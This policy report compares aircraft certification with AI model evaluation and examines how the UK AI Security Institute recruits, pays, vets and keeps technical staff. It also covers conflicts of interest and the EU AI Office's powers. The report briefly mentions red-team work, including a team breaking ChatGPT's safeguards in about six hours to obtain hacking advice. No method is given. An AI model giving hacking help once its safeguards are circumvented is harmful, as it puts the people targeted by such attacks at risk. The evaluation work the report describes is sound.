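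Foreign regulators trusted the FAA less after the 737 MAX crashes. Regulators had usually followed the certifying country's lead on aircraft safety, but China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the international panel's findings a blow to the agency's long-established primacy.

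The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA did so in January 2021, after its own review and test flights, and set some additional conditions. China waited until December 2021. EASA also said it would examine later Boeing designs more closely. Foreign regulators continued to accept American certificates, because repeating all of the FAA's work would have been impractical. Rechecking selected parts of that work required design specialists, so a country with only airline inspectors had to decide which foreign regulator's judgement to follow.

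### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bank supervisors can refuse a bank its licence, and aviation regulators can refuse an aircraft the certificate it needs to carry passengers. If an engineer finds a serious fault, the regulator can block the product until the firm fixes it. AISI can't block a model, so the same expertise gives it less influence. Developers already do most of the safety testing of their own models. This resembles delegated regulation, except that in Britain no official has to approve the testers or their conclusions.

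AI also lacks detailed rules like those aircraft engineers use to check a design. An AI regulator would therefore probably need more experienced staff for each product than an aviation regulator does. Even detailed rules have limits, though. The MAX review showed that a dangerous new design can satisfy old rules, and the people who notice the danger are those who understand the technology.

Aviation regulators can also look at a long accident record, but it is of little help at first in judging a new aircraft type. To be 95% confident that a type has no more than one fatal crash per 3 million flights, they would need to see about 9 million flights without one. Frontier AI models usually have successors within months, and nobody keeps a comparable count of how often people use them or how often serious harm follows. Testers can partly make up for this by running a model many times in a sandbox,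 but only for dangers they have thought to test.

An AI model is harder to withdraw from use than an aircraft. A government can keep a foreign aircraft out of its airspace, and the airline can't copy the plane. The government could also block access to a model that a foreign company runs on its own servers, but it could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Checks before release therefore matter more for open-weight models than for aircraft.

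Foreign AI regulators may have one advantage the FAA lacked. Boeing is a major American exporter, so the politicians overseeing the FAA had a reason to care about Boeing's success. A Canadian or Japanese institute testing an American model has less national pride at stake, though its government may still want the developer's investment.

The biggest difference between certifying aircraft and evaluating AI models is the pace of the work. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017, so the FAA had nearly five years to study the aircraft. An AI safety institute may have only weeks with a model before its release. It can't easily train a new recruit or borrow a specialist from another country in that time, so it needs experienced people on staff before the model arrives.

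## How the UK AI Security Institute recruited from AI labs

In June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was a frontier AI researcher. That was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join in April. By 2026 the department's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff, including people who had left OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI used several methods to attract them, some introduced too late to explain its first hires.

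### From one researcher to more than 100

AISI began as a task force of officials, modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. A month later, in May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he persuaded each of them to let the task force test new models before release. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and could offer recruits early access to frontier models almost from his first day.

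Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. After his first 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a total of more than 50 years. Seven weeks later, after the research team had tripled in size, DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) put the total at 150 years.

| Date | Technical staff | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
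| September 2023 | not published | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not published | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not published |
| July 2026 | over 100 | not published |

The February 2024 figures, from Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), average about seven years per person if both cover the same people. Very few people had spent seven years at a frontier laboratory by then, so the total must include much other machine-learning research. The first recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three Californian organisations that study AI safety: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

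Hogarth also brought in outside specialists. His team had 11 partner organisations by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. They included ARC Evals, which already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Two founders of another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined his team on secondment. With this help, about two dozen researchers could cover hacking, biology and the social effects of AI before the institute had a full team for any of them.

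Growth then slowed to a steadier pace. Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. Between February 2024 and July 2026, the technical staff grew by about 80, a net gain of two to three people a month. Even 100 people is only about 0.3% of the 34,370 leading AI authors and inventors that Stanford HAI counts in the UK.

### Where the senior recruits came from

The table lists seven senior researchers whom AISI or its predecessor announced. The last column gives the place where each worked just before joining.

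| Recruit | Announced | Previous employer | Place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | University of Oxford | Oxford |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | University of Cambridge | Cambridge |
| Jade Leung | October 2023 | OpenAI | not stated |
| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Humane Intelligence | probably the US |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Google DeepMind | probably London |
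| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | University of Oxford | Oxford |
| Pawan Mudigonda | by November 2026 | Google DeepMind | not stated |

Three of the seven worked at British universities, and Gal kept his Oxford post. Two came from London-based Google DeepMind. Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, was the only one to come directly from a frontier lab headquartered in the United States. The announcements do not say where she was living. She has an Oxford doctorate, so if she worked in San Francisco, AISI brought back someone who had trained in Britain.

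By February 2024, Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence and held a Harvard fellowship, had agreed to work with the institute in some other way. Therefore, at most two or three of the senior researchers who stayed longer than a few months could have moved from the United States, and Leung is the only one with a documented earlier tie to Britain.

Irving had spent much of his career in the United States. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists a Stanford doctorate and jobs at Pixar, Google Brain and OpenAI before DeepMind, and in *Reflections on AISI* Irving mentions plans to move "back to the Bay Area". He also writes that he left DeepMind in December 2023 and spent some of the time before he started at AISI, in April 2024, wandering around London. He was probably already living there when AISI approached him. If so, DeepMind had brought him to Britain, and AISI only had to persuade him to change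 employers.

AISI has also attracted people from the United States who came from outside the AI labs. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) profiles Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. After Harvard, he chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

Nobody outside the institute can make this count for most of the staff, because the AI Security Institute's *About* page describes them only as having experience at "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". The recruitment of early staff from Californian organisations suggests that at least a few moved to the UK, although some may have worked for those organisations remotely.

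In May 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to avoid the need for recruits to relocate. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced an office in San Francisco, to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic and work closely with the American institute. The office does not seem to have become a major source of jobs, since all eight openings AISI listed in October 2026 were in London.

Many of the institute's managers came from government. Oliver Ilott, its first director, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Adam Beaumont, formerly the top AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, succeeded him in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Hogarth wrote in September 2023 that building the civil-service team had been as important as building the technical one. AI researchers are unlikely to know how to get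 visas, salary exceptions or a supercomputer from the government.

### Hiring outside open competition

British civil servants normally have to win their posts in a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. Departments use the exceptions for urgent work and for specialist skills they need for a fixed period.

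AISI went to the Commission in 2024. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes roughly this sequence:

1. DSIT argued that AISI had to build its team quickly and could not find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government.
2. The Commission started a pilot called "Class Approvals". It let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition, provided that the posts and the selection process met agreed conditions.
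3. AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on how it was using the exceptions.
4. As its confidence grew, the Commission let DSIT make more of these appointments. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

Candidates for technical posts send a CV and a short written statement. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, they then complete one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

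Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the civil service's usual name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to identify niche technical talent. A panel that cannot see an applicant's name may be unable to review the software or papers the applicant is known for.

Open competition exists to prevent favouritism, which is a real risk in a field this small. In October 2023 Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling people in their networks to join. The technical interviews offer some protection, since even a friend of the director has to pass them. Public scrutiny offers less, because the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, and most of AISI's researchers are probably below that rank.

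The Commission also gives no average hiring time for AISI before or after the change, so it is unclear how much faster hiring became. It reports that leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. As many as six tests and interviews would be hard to fit into that time, let alone a security check.

The pilot can explain little of the institute's early success in recruiting. AISI had 23 technical researchers by 5 February 2024, and Irving, Leung and Summerfield had all agreed to join by then. The Commission dates AISI's request to 2024, so nearly all of these people must have accepted before any Class Approval could have helped. The exceptions may have mattered more later, as the institute grew from about 30 technical staff to more than 100 and needed to hire people less well known than Irving.

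### Visas and security vetting

AISI can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts. Applicants for other posts must meet the normal civil-service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status. The exemption for technical posts lets the institute recruit from a far larger group of specialists, but security vetting rules out some of them.

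| Check | Usual UK residence needed | Where AISI requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | not specified | All posts, with a criminal record check |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | at least 2 recent years | Strongly preferred for many technical posts |
| Security Check | at least 2 recent years | Some posts |
| Developed Vetting | at least 10 years | A few posts, such as some in chemistry and biology |

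An American engineer who moves from California can start work at AISI but may have to wait two years to be eligible for the middle two checks. Wallich said that slow and restrictive clearance stops experts without a long history in the UK from sharing what they know in classified settings. An AISI advert for chemical and biological work, listed in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, requires Developed Vetting. According to the advert, this largely restricts the post to UK nationals, whatever the institute's general policy on nationality.

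The residence rules could also affect British researchers who return after years abroad. Someone who has spent the past decade at OpenAI in San Francisco has the experience an evaluator needs but no recent UK residence, while a foreign researcher who has spent three years at Google DeepMind in London could already be eligible for a Security Check. The rules therefore make a laboratory in the UK more useful to the government, because its foreign staff build up residence while they work there.

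### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil-service base salary plus a technical talent allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay, but it doesn't count towards the pension. *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 AISI job advert, gives the pay scale below. The last column is calculated using the advert's pension rate of 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total pay | Employer pension contribution |
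|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

At Level 7, the allowance almost doubles the salary:

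£74,605 + £70,395 = £145,000

AISI contributes 28.97% of £74,605 to the pension, or about £21,600 a year, which brings the package to roughly £166,600. If it paid the same rate on the whole salary, the contribution would be about £42,000, so using an allowance saves the government around £20,400 a year for each person at this level.

Pay at the top of the scale has not kept up with rising prices. An earlier advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, also listed Level 7 pay of £145,000, with a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance. The base salary later rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount, which left total pay unchanged but added about £1,700 in pension contributions.

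According to its *Research Director* advert, the AI Security Institute usually pays senior technical staff £105,000 to £145,000, but will consider paying more for that post.

### How far this falls short of laboratory pay

The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. An ordinary AISI researcher could earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000 in May 2026, so even a $2 million package would have been about ten times as much. That gap is much wider than the 50% premium that finance workers earned on average in 2006, according to Philippon and Reshef.

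Some AISI staff gave up less than that. Multimillion-dollar offers probably go mostly to experienced researchers, and a junior engineer's alternative could be an ordinary software job. Pay also varies between cities, so the best comparison would be with what Google DeepMind or OpenAI offers for a similar job in London, which many of AISI's candidates would otherwise take.

Shares can also make up much of these packages, and nobody knows their eventual value when the candidate decides. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government, to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and a possible $900 billion in May 2026. Someone who turned down $100,000 of its shares in early 2023 could have missed out on as much as $22 million, almost none of which would have appeared in a salary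 comparison made that year. New share issues would have reduced that figure.

AISI's pay looks much more generous when compared with that of other public-interest employers. An October 2026 advert from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offers £96,000 to £115,000 for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. AISI's Level 7 pays 26% more than the top of that range. An academic who joins AISI may therefore get a pay rise, while a colleague from a frontier laboratory takes a large cut. That may be one reason so many of the senior recruits came from universities.

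AISI could afford to pay somewhat more, but it could not match the laboratories' pay. It reports funding of £66 million a year. Paying 100 technical staff at Level 7 would cost about £16.7 million a year in salaries and pension contributions, a quarter of that budget. Paying them $2 million each would cost $200 million, more than double the budget. A government with less money could still afford AISI's salaries for a smaller team, since twenty people at Level 7 would cost about £3.3 million a year before payroll taxes and overheads.

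### Why people accept less

Hogarth's team wrote in 2023, "We can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Its senior recruits' accounts fit that description. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Jade Leung* that Leung took a big pay cut because she wanted a body that represented the public to shape decisions about AI, rather than leave them to the companies that build the models.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons. He worried that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and he thought too few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He was also relieved to leave an AI lab, where safety research can speed up AI development as well as make it safer.

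Part of the institute's offer to recruits was influence on government. Within days of starting, Irving was checking the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Few researchers at a company or university get to do such work in their first week. The institute also advertises direct lines to the Prime Minister's office and work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

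Early model access and computing power are attractive mainly to academics. A professor who joins AISI can test models that no university has seen, and the institute has priority access to public supercomputers. Someone who leaves Google DeepMind loses some access. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. Irving accepts that some research is easier inside a company, especially work that needs large-scale training or a full view of a model's internal workings. But he says he had underestimated how much useful safety research people could do outside the companies.

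AISI's staff have published in *Science* and released software that other institutes use, and the institute promises them freedom from product pressure. But it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so a university would better suit researchers who want to publish everything.

Early recruits also made later ones easier to attract. When Hogarth was hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that the government would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving. Seven months later, Hogarth announced that it had hired Irving, and in the same report invited other researchers to work with Irving, Leung, Summerfield and Gal. A new institute elsewhere could spend more on its first two or three appointments to make later recruitment easier.

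All this evidence comes from people who accepted jobs at AISI, and some of it is from recruitment material. Candidates who chose a laboratory instead have no reason to write about AISI, and they might have mentioned money more often. Some who joined saw the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they tolerated the lower pay partly because they did not expect to earn it for long. By September 2026, both Irving and Leung had announced that they were leaving their full-time roles for personal or family reasons.

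Other countries can copy only some of what AISI offered. Any government can give technical staff a say in policy. But AISI told its first recruits that they would be building the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models, and no later institute can say that. The companies had also promised AISI early access to their models before it had hired most of its staff, and few governments could obtain such a promise today.

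### What the money and staff produced

In its annual accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) credits AISI with testing more than 30 leading models and reaching access agreements with the major developers. That total includes all models tested since the institute was founded. TIME reported a total of 16 in January 2025, so the pace of testing changed little as the staff grew, although each test was probably becoming larger.

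The institute has a much bigger budget than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The New York Times reported the Center's 2026 budget as about $10 million, while AISI's £66 million is worth nearly $90 million. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, faster than a government could have if it had to find testers first.

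AISI's red teams have also found weaknesses that developers could fix. Beaumont (2025) says in *Our 2025 year in review* that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. In 2026, Davies and his team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking advice from it. Davies told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports.

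Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective", and on this record it clearly employs capable people. It is harder to judge how much safer it has made AI, because, as TIME noted in 2025, the institute often did not disclose its test results or whether companies had acted on them. Developers also have their own red teams, which might have found some of the same weaknesses a little later.

### Separating the effects of pay, rules and location

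AISI offered higher pay, faster hiring, visas, early access and a location near Google DeepMind, all within about three years. With only one institute to study, nobody can tell how much each of these helped recruitment. The American institute is a poor comparison because it differs in budget, political support and distance from the main labs.

The organisations to which the Civil Service Commission has extended Class Approvals could provide a better test of whether the hiring rules or the pay matter more. Some of them may have the new hiring rules without AISI's pay scale. If they also recruit strong technical staff, the rules probably matter more than the allowance. If their candidates keep refusing offers because of the salary, a government that copied only the rules would not get the results it wanted.

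AISI could use its own records to compare how long similar posts stay open with and without Developed Vetting, which would give a rough measure of how much the residence rules slow hiring. It could also count the candidates who refused an offer at each pay level and look at where they went instead. In October 2026 the institute listed few vacancies, and half of them were general expressions of interest. Such a short list could mean that it had nearly everyone it needed or that it had stopped expanding.

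Other middle powers would learn most from knowing how many of AISI's technical staff already lived in Britain when they applied. If 80 of the first 100 did, a country without a frontier lab should expect much more trouble recruiting than Britain had, even at the same salaries. If only 30 did, visas and an attractive mission can attract specialists from abroad, and Canada or South Korea could reasonably try the same approach.

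## Keeping expert staff and keeping them independent

AISI's technical staff grew by about 80 between February 2024 and July 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many people left. If a tenth of the staff had left each year, the institute would have lost about 15 people and hired about 95. If a quarter had left each year, it would have lost nearly 40 and hired almost 120.

### Who has left

Some individual departures are public. The table includes Jade Leung, who gave up her full-time roles but still works with the institute.

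| Person | Work at AISI | Time there | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Helped to found it | up to 2 years | not announced on leaving |
| Tom Reed | Testing models before release | not stated | GovAI, a think tank, then 80,000 Hours |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | at least 2 years | Resolution, a research non-profit |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau | Alignment research | not stated | Resolution |
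| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | about 3 years | Vice-chair of AISI, Stanford fellowship |

Rajkumar left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Reed now hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. None of the people in the table appears to have gone straight to a frontier laboratory. This is weak evidence about the rest of the staff, because a founder or podcast host is much easier to trace than an engineer who quietly joins OpenAI.

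Leung stepped back at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She became vice-chair, began advising the government's AI Taskforce on security, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

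In *Reflections on AISI*, written after AISI published its Mythos results in April 2026, Irving gives family reasons for leaving AISI and returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. By 13 October, the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) gave his new title as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution. He planned to keep advising AISI.

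The institute also changed its director that summer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports the appointment of Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up AISI. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, and became the third person to run the institute in under three years. Replacing an interim director is routine, and two personal decisions are too few to show a trend. But within a few months, the changes affected three of the five leaders AISI had named on its website.

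Resolution also recruited several people from AISI's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. When they announced Resolution, its founders named Irving, Holness-Tofts and Pfau and said more of the team's researchers were joining. The team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research fund.

### Why staff might leave

AISI has recruited people by offering them a public mission, which helps it compete with companies more than with non-profits that have a similar aim. One such non-profit, Resolution, wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hopes to raise $100–150 million initially, more than AISI spends in a year. Its main base is in Berkeley, but some researchers work remotely from London, so an AISI employee could join without moving house. Resolution's founders accept that experienced researchers are scarce and that their hiring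 may make the shortage worse.

Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they may need to raise the alarm in public and thought this would be easier from outside. Some government researchers may feel the same way about the civil service, which expects its staff to support ministers' policies.

Pay is an obvious reason to leave for a laboratory, but the small differences in pay between senior roles may matter too. *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for its director, offered £100,000 to £162,500. The top of that range is only 12% above the £145,000 that a senior researcher can earn. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 does not increase the employer's pension contribution. Someone who reaches Level 7 at 32 has little more to gain from promotion.

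Hiring and vetting rules can also limit careers. A specialist hired for a fixed period without open competition may have to compete for the job to keep it. A foreign researcher who doesn't yet qualify for Developed Vetting can't move into some of the chemical and biological posts.

The Civil Service Commission describes AISI's candidates as some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields. A few years at the institute probably make them even more attractive to employers, because they will have tested unreleased models from several competing developers.

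### What keeps staff, and what remains when they go

Besides model access and computing power, the AI Security Institute offers staff five days a year for learning, money for conferences and some remote work abroad, according to its careers page. These benefits cost little compared with matching an AI laboratory's pay, but their effect on retention is unknown.

Irving's account suggests a job that grows in scope can make up for limited chances of promotion. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), but by the end he was spending 80% of it across most of AISI's research teams. He also found that government bureaucracy got in the way less over time, because the institute's results earned it more freedom. A new institute has no results yet, so its first recruits may have to put up with more bureaucracy.

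Some staff turnover is useful because it brings in newer knowledge, provided that experienced people overlap with their replacements. A researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2023, for example, has never seen from the inside how the company trains its 2026 models. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want the government to retain its expertise at the frontier but also to "constantly refresh" it.

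AISI can keep its software, private test questions and transcripts when the staff who produced them leave. It also has a written account of what went wrong in the July incident. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools, so some future recruits will already know how to use them.

Judgement is harder to record. A transcript shows which prompts a tester tried, but may not show why the tester suspected the model could do better. The institute also loses a departing employee's personal contacts at the developers. Part-time advisers such as Irving can answer questions about past decisions, but they can't replace a full-time evaluator when a new model arrives and the institute has two weeks to test it.

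Departures also do more damage when they are concentrated in one team. An institute with ten teams of ten can lose one person from each and still have nine people in every team who know the work, but if all ten leave the same team, that team has to start again. AISI's alignment research is therefore probably more exposed than its cyber testing, which produced the Zero Energy results after both Leung and Irving had left their full-time posts. However, staff would have done much of the work on that test before the two left.

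### Former employers, shares and future jobs

People who join AISI from a laboratory may have to test models built by their friends, and may still own shares in the company. Suppose an evaluator holds $1 million of shares in a former employer, and a damaging test result would cut their value by 5%. Reporting it would cost the evaluator $50,000, about a quarter of AISI's top technical salary. The shares would also give the evaluator a reason to be harsh on competing developers, so the conflict would remain even if the evaluator never tested the former employer's models.

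AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic stake and arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, another developer. He kept working for his investment firm, Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about investing in companies directly within the institute's scope. These arrangements greatly reduce his financial interest, but they depend on him keeping the two jobs separate.

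Secondments create a different problem, because a person on secondment works for the institute but expects to return to another employer, which may also be paying them. This is a minor concern if the employer is a university, but someone seconded from a frontier developer should not test that developer's models or see confidential information about its competitors.

Staff who hope to join a developer later could treat it leniently. Research on SEC lawyers is fairly reassuring about this risk, but it may not apply to AI. Former officials can also use their contacts on a company's behalf. At the October hearing, Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when the government founded AISI.

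Britain has separate rules for interests that officials hold in office and jobs they take afterwards. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare shares and business interests that they could further through their official position. The Business Appointment Rules cover later jobs, and can delay a move or impose conditions such as a temporary lobbying ban. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review that recommended modernising these rules for senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. Most AISI researchers probably rank below that level, so they may face lighter checks than senior officials who know less about unreleased models.

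### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

In September 2026, a dispute over Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tested how the government handles a serious conflict of interest. ARIA spends public money on high-risk science. Clifford had also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser and had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, to deal with governments outside North America, and planned to remain ARIA's chair.

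Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. She called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (withdrawing from the decisions concerned).

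Clifford decided to resign two days later. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian, cited by Stan, reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

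Clifford would remain chair until 6 November, about nine weeks after his Anthropic job became public. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest. His letter does not allege that Clifford misused any information.

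McDonald did not answer the most important of Onwurah's questions, which was what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. A chair who withdraws from every decision that might affect Anthropic can't fully lead an agency that funds so much AI research. If he withdraws only from decisions that name the company, he can still influence which fields receive money. The government could have avoided this problem by making him choose in August between the two jobs.

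The case provides little evidence about AISI's testers, who don't run a public funding agency and need technical knowledge that few people outside the laboratories have. But it shows that privately approved safeguards may not satisfy Parliament once the conflict becomes public.

### Safeguards that keep the expertise

A government could avoid some of these conflicts by refusing to hire from AI companies, but it would then lose people like Irving. Its tests could also end up favouring the developers even more. An inexperienced evaluator who fails to bring out a model's dangerous abilities will overstate its safety, as a biased evaluator might do on purpose.

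Working at a laboratory can still narrow a person's thinking, and selling their shares would not fix that. Irving says he had "AI lab blinders" on when he left DeepMind, and he attributes the narrow range of safety work inside companies partly to groupthink.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Judging a former employer | Can exclude the people who know the model best |
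| Selling shares | Gaining money from a test result | Shares in a private company can be hard to sell |
| Waiting period | Taking fresh secrets to a developer | Can put off applicants |
| Mixed teams | One person's bias or blind spots | Needs several experienced staff |
| Publication | Lenient treatment that nobody notices | Some results are too dangerous to release |

Selling shares should come first, because it removes a financial motive without losing expertise. Evaluators should sell their shares in all frontier developers, for the reason given above. If an evaluator can't sell, the institute could assign them to work that has no effect on any developer's value, such as building general testing software.

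Full recusal can leave a small institute short of experienced evaluators. If two of its four came from Google DeepMind, it would lose half of them whenever it tested a DeepMind model. A mixed team can use their knowledge without giving them the final say. The former DeepMind staff could suggest prompts and tools, while a colleague from elsewhere decides when the team has tried hard enough and approves the conclusions.

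Waiting periods would be easier to accept if the government paid for them. If 20 AISI researchers left for developers each year, and each received six months' pay at £145,000 a year while they waited, the cost would be £1.45 million, or about 2% of the institute's budget. Six months is long enough for much of what they know about unreleased models to become public or go out of date. Additional months would protect less information than the first six and would make the institute a less attractive place to work.

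AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders often can't check whether it has been lenient. For each evaluation, it could at least publish how many of the staff involved had worked for the developer and what safeguards applied to them. Over several years, researchers could then compare the findings of teams with and without former employees.

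## The European AI Office: legal powers and a small technical staff

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order an AI developer to hand over documents, open a model to testing or withdraw it from the European market, none of which AISI can do. But the Commission acts through its AI Office, whose safety unit had only 38 people when these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

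The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models or put them on the market. All of these providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate.

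Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that all the powers below became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes the first three as steps of increasing severity.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand technical documents and other information | As a first step |
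| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it | If the information is not enough, or the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the provider | If the provider breaks the rules or obstructs the Commission |

To evaluate a model, officials can demand its source code and access through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses. They can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards. The Commission can hold a similar dialogue before issuing an order under Article 93, and if the company promises to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. This suits a small regulator because the company's engineers do most of the work, though the regulator's staff still have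 to judge whether the promised fix would be good enough.

The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Article 101 applies the same limit to companies that ignore a request or refuse access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) also gives 3% for misleading answers. With a lower limit for these cases, a company could save money by hiding evidence of a serious breach.

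The Act is weaker before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Act generally exempts testing at that stage, when AISI usually gets to examine a model.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models may pose systemic risks received extra questions. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers. The questions covered safety and copyright. TIC's en la Web reports that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no training summary.

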